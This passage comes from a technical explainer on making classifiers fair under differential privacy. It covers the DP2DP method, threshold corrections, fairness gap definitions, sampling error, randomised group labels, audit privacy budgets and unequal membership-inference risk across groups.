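Since nobody is in both sets, the privacy budget of the whole procedure is the larger of the two phases' budgets, not their sum. If both phases have ε = 1, the total is also ε = 1.

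The privacy formula printed in the paper is unsafe for choosing the noise in phase 2. The algorithm adds noise to the batch sum, but the formula assumes it is added to the average, so with batches of 128 the formula gives noise 128 times too small. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to enter a batch. Because the program picks the group first, it draws each woman in Adult about 1.5 times as often as the formula assumes. The ε values in the experiments come from Google's privacy accounting library, which does not necessarily share the first problem. A developer should also calculate ε with this library, using the probability that a given member of the smallest group is drawn.

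### Why labels matter for only one of the criteria

Phase 2 does not need labels because demographic parity does not involve true outcomes. Accuracy still depends on true outcomes, but phase 2 accounts for them only through the probabilities from phase 1.

The lender in the previous section, with 10,000 completed loans and 90,000 recent applications, can run phase 1 on the loans and phase 2 on the applications. Say and colleagues prove that the expected demographic parity gap is at most

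ρ + C × ln(N)/√N,

where ρ is the target gap and N is the number of unlabelled people. The second term is 2.4 times smaller with 90,000 people than with 10,000, if C stays the same. Up to the logarithm, this is the rate of the best non-private methods. It holds however bad the probabilities from phase 1 are, so a poor model still comes out fair, though not accurate.

A developer can't calculate a number from the theorem because the constant C is unknown. The theorem also assumes N² training steps, which would be about 95 million for the 9,768 unlabelled people in the Adult experiment, but that experiment used 100 steps.

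Equalized odds does involve true outcomes, so an extension to it would need labels in phase 2, as Say and colleagues acknowledge.

*Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (2019) gives a partial solution to the problem of missing outcomes, using a non-private method for equal opportunity. The method estimates each person's probability of a positive outcome from labelled data, then sets the thresholds on unlabelled data, using the estimated probabilities in place of the missing outcomes. If a lender approves 100 people in group 1 who each have an estimated 80% chance of repaying, and rejects 100 with an estimated 20% chance, it is expected to approve 80 repayers and reject 20, so the estimated TPR is 80%.

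The method therefore still needs labels, and its result is accurate only if the probabilities are. If 40% of the rejected people would actually have repaid, the true TPR is 67%, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the mistake. The selection rate is 50% whether or not the probabilities are right. Privacy noise in phase 1 would make such mistakes more likely, especially in small cells, but it cannot make a selection rate wrong.

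### Results on Adult and other datasets

Say and colleagues tested DP2DP on the Adult dataset at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, with gender as the group. They used 55% of the records to train a logistic regression, 20% as unlabelled data and 25% for testing, and averaged 15 runs. DP2DP made fewer errors than DP-FERMI and two methods by Tran and colleagues at a similar or smaller demographic parity gap, and it came close to its non-private version. Say and colleagues report similar results on the Credit Card and Parkinsons datasets. They present the results in charts, without exact figures.

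The methods are compared under slightly different conditions. The figures for the other methods come from the public code repository of Lowy and colleagues, whose standard set-up protects only group membership. DP2DP protects the full record at the same ε, which makes its result more impressive. However, unlike DP-FERMI, DP2DP sets separate thresholds for men and women, and part of its advantage may come from that.

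*Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) presents a second correction for demographic parity. Its results suggest that the advantage over DP-FERMI can be small. In one comparison, the corrected model was 79.1% accurate with a gap of 0.7 points. DP-FERMI had a gap of 1.7 points at the same accuracy, but a stronger regulariser reduced the gap to 0.7 points, at 78.8% accuracy.

*Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) extends the idea to models that predict a number, such as a crime rate. Its method estimates each group's distribution of predictions from a histogram with Laplace noise, then remaps the predictions so that the groups' distributions match.

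### A simpler threshold search with a privacy problem

Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, give a simpler way to set the two thresholds for demographic parity. Their method trains the private probabilities on half of the data. On the other half, it computes the demographic parity gap for every possible value of the adjustment c, which gives a falling curve. It then adds one random number to the whole curve and picks the smallest c at which the shifted curve meets the target. With 2,000 people in the smaller group of the second half, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the random number has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Xue and Yu prove that the gap exceeds its target by an amount on the order of 1/√N + 1/(Nε), ignoring logarithmic factors.

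The method does not seem private as described. The curve changes only at values of c that correspond to some applicant's score, so the chosen c reveals one applicant's score exactly. In the example, c has about a 4% chance of matching the score of a particular person near the crossing point. If that person had different features, the probability of choosing that same value would be zero. Differential privacy allows a difference of only 0.001% in that case.

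Their main algorithm avoids the problem. It counts the people whose scores fall into each fixed interval, adds separate noise to each count, and chooses c from a fixed grid. It was designed for data held on several servers, but a developer with a single dataset can use it too. Neither algorithm uses true outcomes to set the thresholds, though Xue and Yu split one labelled dataset instead of using unlabelled data.

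### What each method protects

Say et al. describe the earlier work by Jagielski et al. and Lowy et al. as protecting only the sensitive attribute, but the theorems in those papers are broader.

The remark is right about the equalized odds correction, the algorithm Say and colleagues meant, but not about the learner–auditor game. Jagielski and colleagues state that the game also protects the features if the learner chooses from a finite list of classifiers fixed in advance.

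Lowy and colleagues also extend DP-FERMI to full-record privacy, though only their more general theorem covers the loss. Their experiments protect only group membership by default, which probably explains the remark.

The equalized odds correction can also protect the full record without extra noise in the correction itself. The following argument is a derivation, not a published theorem. Once the classifier is fixed, changing a person's entire record still moves that person from one of the eight counts to another, so the sensitivity is 2, the same as when only the group changes. The starting classifier must also be private, and the developer can train it with DP-SGD. The privacy budgets of the two steps add up if both use the same people, but not if the counts come from different people, as in DP2DP. The fairness bound still applies because it holds for any starting classifier.

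### When a developer can use them

The two corrections need different data:

| | Correction by Jagielski and colleagues | DP2DP |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
| Input from the model | Yes-or-no decisions | Probabilities |
| True outcomes for the correction | Needed | Not needed |
| Number of people that matters most | Smallest cell | Smallest group |
| Group of each new applicant | Needed | Needed |
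| Random decisions | Usually | No |
| Privacy in the published proof | Group only | Full record |

Both methods treat two applicants with the same features differently if they belong to different groups. This is an obstacle for many lenders because the revised Regulation B prohibits it for race and sex. Jagielski and colleagues call it a form of "disparate treatment" and warn that it is not allowed in some applications. Differential privacy is not a defence, because it does not restrict how the lender uses a new applicant's race.

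Correcting decisions after training can also be impractical if only a regulator holds the racial data. The lender and the regulator can run a cryptographic protocol together once to train a model, but probably not for every loan application.

Random decisions may be hard to defend too. In the lending example, the equalized odds correction has the lender refuse one in nine of the group 0 applicants whom the classifier approved, and the lender could give them no explanation except chance. DP2DP gives everyone with the same features and group the same decision.

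If the law and the data allow both methods, a developer should choose the criterion first, for the reasons given earlier. A developer who wants equalized odds should then count the people in the smallest cell, adding a little noise to the count if the groups are private. At ε = 1, a few hundred people keep the typical error from privacy below 1 point, though the proven bound stays below 5 points only with more than about 830. With a few dozen, neither the correction nor any check on it will be reliable. A developer who wants demographic parity can collect more applications without waiting for outcomes.

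A developer who is not allowed to use the applicant's group at decision time has to build the fairness criterion into training, with a method such as DP-FERMI or, given enough data, the learner–auditor game. Developing a version of DP2DP that does not need the group is an open problem, according to Say and colleagues.

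## Checking and reporting the result

To check whether a private model meets its fairness target, a developer measures its decisions on people whose data was not used in training. Two developers can still reach different answers about the same training method if they define the gap between groups differently, test on too few people, or draw different random noise for privacy.

### Gap definitions in common use

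Suppose a lender tests a model on 4,000 applicants and gets these results:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (selection rate) | 1,440 of 3,200 (45%) | 252 of 800 (31.5%) |
| Repayers approved (TPR) | 1,280 of 1,600 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Defaulters approved (FPR) | 160 of 1,600 (10%) | 132 of 600 (22%) |

Common definitions give different gaps for these decisions, in percentage points:

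| Definition | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between two groups | 13.5 | 20 |
| Largest difference from the overall rate | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| Average of the TPR and FPR differences, ignoring signs | – | 16 |
| Average of the TPR and FPR differences, keeping signs | – | −4 |

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, reports the largest difference in rates between any two groups by default. It can also compare each group with the overall rate, as Lowy and colleagues do. This second measure is never larger than the first, because the overall rate always lies between the highest and lowest group rates. For demographic parity with two equally large groups, it is half the first.

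AIF360, another open-source library, has a function that keeps the signs of the TPR and FPR differences when it combines them. Group 1's TPR is 20 points lower than group 0's and its FPR is 12 points higher, so the two differences partly cancel. If group 1's FPR were 30%, both rates would differ by 20 points, but the score would be zero, which AIF360's documentation describes as "equality of odds". A user reported this to AIF360 as an error in April 2024. A related AIF360 function avoids the problem by ignoring the signs.

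Averaging the signed TPR and FPR differences is particularly risky with private models, because noise often lowers a group's TPR and raises its FPR, giving the differences opposite signs that can cancel out. In the Fairlearn discussion of a proposal to add an average, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one contributor advises computing the two rates separately, since even an average of absolute differences can hide a trade-off between them.

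With three or more groups, reporting the average difference between pairs of groups also gives a lower figure than reporting the largest. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) lists both as measures of demographic parity. For selection rates of 45%, 43% and 25%, the largest difference is 20 points and the average is about 13.

Researchers often treat a gap below 10 percentage points as acceptable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows this practice for demographic parity but calls it a research convention, not a legal standard. The threshold is a poor guide when rates are low, because a small difference can then mean a large ratio between groups.

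### Sampling error

A rate p measured on n people has a 95% margin of error of about 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose the lender tests classifier 1, which meets equalized odds, on 500 people from each group. As before, the base rates are 50% in group 0 and 20% in group 1.

| | People measured in group 1 | Rate in group 1 | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 | 24% ± 4 | 21 ± 6 points |
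| TPR | 100 | 80% ± 8 | 0 ± 9 points |
| FPR | 400 | 10% ± 3 | 0 ± 5 points |

The margin of error for the true positive rate (TPR) is twice that for the selection rate because the TPR is measured only on the 100 of the 500 people who repay. Even if the measured TPRs were equal, the true difference could be as large as 9 percentage points.

Sampling error can also make a fair model look unfair, because the measured gap cannot be negative and so errors in either direction raise it above zero. Classifier 1 has a true equalized odds gap of zero, but its measured gap would average about 4 points in tests of this size. To measure the TPR difference to within 2.5 points, the lender would need about 2,000 repayers from each group, which means about 10,000 people from group 1. Measuring the difference in selection rates to the same precision would require about 2,600 people from each group.

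These problems are worse for intersectional groups, such as women in a particular age range. If the lender splits the 500 people in group 1 into five equal age groups, each has 100 people and about 20 repayers. The margin of error rises to about 8 points for the selection rate and 18 points for the TPR.

The largest gap also grows with the number of groups. Suppose a model has a TPR of 80% and a selection rate of 24% in each of ten groups of this size. By chance alone, the highest and lowest measured TPRs will differ by about 27 points on average, and the selection rates by about 13. A developer should therefore choose the groups before looking at the results and publish the number of people in each cell. If a cell is too small to measure, the developer should say so instead of leaving it out.

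### Warning signs

A model that gives everyone the same decision has a gap of zero on both criteria, and a model that decides almost at random has gaps close to zero. Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, trained small neural networks with DP-SGD at five privacy levels, using 50 random seeds at each. A seed fixes a training run's random choices, including its privacy noise. One task was to classify people as professors or nurses from their online biographies, with equal numbers of each.

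Without privacy, the model was 96% accurate and had a demographic parity gap of 52 points between men and women. At ε = 0.1 the gap was only 8 points, but accuracy had fallen to 56%, barely better than a coin flip. The equalized odds gap was 7 points without privacy and 8 points with it.

Another warning sign is one gap growing while the other stays the same or shrinks. On Adult, with sex as the group, Naidu found that the demographic parity gap was 18.4 points without privacy and 18.0 at ε = 0.5, while the equalized odds gap rose from 13.6 to 22.2 points. A developer who checked only selection rates would have concluded that privacy did no harm.

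Results may also vary widely between seeds. At ε = 0.1, the equalized odds gap on Adult averaged 25 points with a standard deviation of 14, so a gap of 11 or 40 points in a single run would not be unusual. The average demographic parity gap was almost the same as without privacy, but its standard deviation rose from 3.0 to 7.5 points. A lender deploys a single model, so it needs to test that model rather than rely on an average of 50.

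### What to report

A reader can judge a private model's fairness if the developer publishes:

- the number of people, base rate, selection rate, TPR and FPR for every group, with margins of error;
- both gaps, including the one the developer did not target, and the definition used for each;
- accuracy, next to the accuracy of a model that predicts the more common outcome for everyone;
- ε and δ, with the privacy loss from tuning included, since that can raise the total from 5 to 27 or more;
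- whether the guarantee covers only group membership or the full record, and whether it compares datasets by adding, removing or replacing a record;
- how much the gaps vary between seeds.

The group rates matter most because readers can use them to calculate any of the gaps above and the ratios that legal tests use.

Measuring the variation between seeds weakens the privacy guarantee. If a developer trains ten models on the same records at ε = 1 and publishes results from all of them, the total privacy loss can reach ε = 10, the sum of the ten values. Training on similar public data, if any exists, would roughly show the variation without this added loss.

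### When group labels are randomised

Sometimes nobody holds accurate group data. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) covers the case where each person randomises their own answer before sharing it, a method called randomised response. With k groups, a person reports their true group with probability e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε) and each other group with probability 1/(k − 1 + e^ε). With two groups and ε = 1.1, people report their true group 75% of the time.

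If the lender's 4,000 test applicants report their groups this way, the expected results are:

| | Reported group 0 | Reported group 1 | Gap between reported groups | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone approved | 1,143 of 2,600 | 549 of 1,400 | 5 points | 13.5 points |
| Repayers approved | 990 of 1,250 | 410 of 550 | 5 points | 20 points |
| Defaulters approved | 153 of 1,350 | 139 of 850 | 5 points | 12 points |

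Each reported group mixes people from both true groups, so the gap between the reported groups' rates is smaller than the gap between the true groups' rates. A lender with a target gap of about 5 points might think this model meets both criteria.

Mozannar and colleagues recover the true rates by solving a system of linear equations. For randomised response, the solution simplifies to

demographic parity: selection rate of group a = (K × Sₐ − S) / (K × Nₐ − N).

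Here Nₐ is the number of people who report group a, Sₐ is the number of them whom the lender approves, and N and S are the totals for all groups. For equalized odds, the lender uses the same formula but counts only people with true outcome y:

equalized odds: rate of group a given y = (K × Sₐ,ᵧ − Sᵧ) / (K × Nₐ,ᵧ − Nᵧ).

In the example, K = 4. Group 1's selection rate is (4 × 549 − 1,692) / (4 × 1,400 − 4,000) = 504/1,600, or 31.5%. Its TPR is (4 × 410 − 1,400) / (4 × 550 − 1,800) = 240/400, or 60%. Both match the true rates.

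Actual counts vary around these expected counts, and the formula magnifies the variation. Randomisation alone typically moves the estimate of group 1's selection rate by 3.5 points and its TPR by 8 points. Mozannar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error for equalized odds, but it is far too loose for a test of this size. When the smallest cell holds 5% of the data, as it does here, bringing the limit down to 5 points would take about 15 billion people.

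The formulas require a model that does not use the reported group. If the lender corrects decisions separately for each reported group, it must first estimate the original model's rates and then allow for false reports. Suppose the correction keeps 90% of approvals for people who report group 0 and all of them for people who report group 1. Real members of group 0 keep 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 100% = 92.5% of their approvals.

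Mozannar and colleagues also consider people who may decline to state their group. If that choice depends only on their group and true outcome, the people who answer still give correct TPRs and FPRs, but their selection rate can differ from the whole group's. This makes equalized odds easier to check than demographic parity. For example, if every repayer in group 1 answers but only half of the defaulters do, the lender sees 186 approvals among 500 people, a selection rate of 37% instead of 31.5%.

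### How audits use the privacy budget

Publishing a gap can reveal someone's group, even if the model is private. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) studies a company whose developers cannot see group data but can ask a compliance team for the gap of any model they submit.

The developers can submit two models that differ only in one applicant, whom the first rejects and the second approves. In the lender's test set, approving that applicant raises group 1's selection rate by 0.125 points if the applicant belongs to group 1, or group 0's rate by 0.031 points if the applicant belongs to group 0. The change in the reported difference reveals the applicant's group. The attack also works for equalized odds and for gaps reported without a sign. When one group is much smaller than the other, the developers can work out everyone's group from far fewer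 queries than there are people.

Adding noise to each answer prevents this, but the noise must be large if it has to protect every possible dataset, because in a group of one, a single person can change the rate from 0% to 100%. Hamman and colleagues instead adjust the noise to the actual dataset, using a method that limits what the noise level itself reveals. In their experiments, this gave more accurate answers than the ordinary Laplace mechanism.

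A developer could also reuse the eight noisy counts from the correction for equalized odds, which are enough to calculate every group rate and both gaps. At ε = 1, the noise would typically move the TPR of group 1's 200 repayers by about 1 point, less than the sampling error. But if the developer audits 20 models on the same people within a total of ε = 1, and the ε values are simply added, each audit can use only ε = 0.05, and the typical error from noise rises to about 20 points.

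As with DP2DP, using different people for training and testing means that the privacy budgets for the two steps don't have to be added together. If the developer chooses a model by its test results, that model's fairness gap is probably small partly by luck, so the final figures should come from people whose data was not used for training or tuning.

### Unequal privacy risk

Demographic parity and equalized odds compare a model's decisions across groups, so neither measures whether every group's privacy is equally protected. The privacy budget sets the same limit on everyone's risk, but the actual risk can be further below that limit for some groups than for others.

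In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure differences in privacy risk between groups using membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a person's record was in the training data. They define a person's risk as twice the attack's accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores zero. A group's risk is the average over its members, and the disparity is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest risk.

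Earlier audits used a single cut-off for everyone or one per group, which can miss people who are individually easy to identify. Yang and colleagues train 400 models, randomly include or exclude each person from each model's training data, and set a separate cut-off for every record. On MNIST, with the ten digits treated as groups, DP-SGD slightly increased the measured disparity in an earlier audit, from 2.5 to 2.6 points, but reduced it in the new audit, from 4.9 to 3.5.

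Part of the higher risk measured in the new audit is probably an artefact, because the audit chooses each cut-off using the same results it then scores. With 400 models, this could add about 6 points to a person's measured risk even if nothing leaked. But it should affect all groups similarly, so it matters less for the disparity between them.

On Adult, the disparity between women and men fell from 0.42 points without privacy to 0.27 at ε = 10 and 0.20 at ε = 1. Across five ethnic groups on UTK-Face, it fell from 1.75 to 1.19 and 0.24 at the same settings. Yang and colleagues found that groups with larger gradients were at greater risk, so they changed DP-SGD to clip those groups' gradients more. This reduced the disparity on Adult at ε = 10 from 0.27 to 0.16 with almost no loss of accuracy. The change did not help on UTK-Face at ε = 1, and it did not remove existing unfairness in the models'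 decisions.

### Privacy cost as a fairness criterion

Naidu argues that a group exposed to more privacy risk should receive more benefit in return, and proposes a criterion called the Privacy-Cost Equity Ratio:

ratio = selection rate / overfitting gap.

The overfitting gap is the model's accuracy on a group's training records minus its accuracy on that group's test records. It is an easily computed stand-in for privacy risk, since models often leak more about records they have memorised. The criterion requires the ratio to be equal across groups. In the non-private biography model, the ratio was about 29 for men and about 7.5 for women. The model predicted "professor" for far fewer women and had also memorised their records more.

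Naidu acknowledges that this is one moral position among several. The position also conflicts with demographic parity when the groups' overfitting gaps differ, because groups with the same selection rate then have different ratios.

The ratio is hard to measure for private models because their overfitting gaps are often well below 1 point. To avoid dividing by almost zero, Naidu replaces any gap below a minimum with that minimum, usually 0.1 points. With this adjustment, on Adult with race as the group, the ratios were closest to equal without privacy, while models with ε = 5 or 10 came closest to demographic parity. The published figures also show that with a minimum of 1 point, the ratios were least equal without privacy, which contradicts Naidu's claim that the reversal is robust. At that minimum, most of the overfitting gaps were replaced with the same value, so the criterion mostly measured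 demographic parity again.

The criterion also works badly when a positive prediction is harmful, as on COMPAS. If one group has twice the rate of harmful predictions and twice the overfitting gap, its ratio equals the other group's, and the criterion treats the result as fair. Naidu reports that Black defendants on COMPAS receive more harmful predictions and have greater privacy exposure. At ε = 5, however, the average overfitting gap was 0.65 points for both groups, so the difference came from the predictions. Publishing each group's selection rate and overfitting gap separately would show this.
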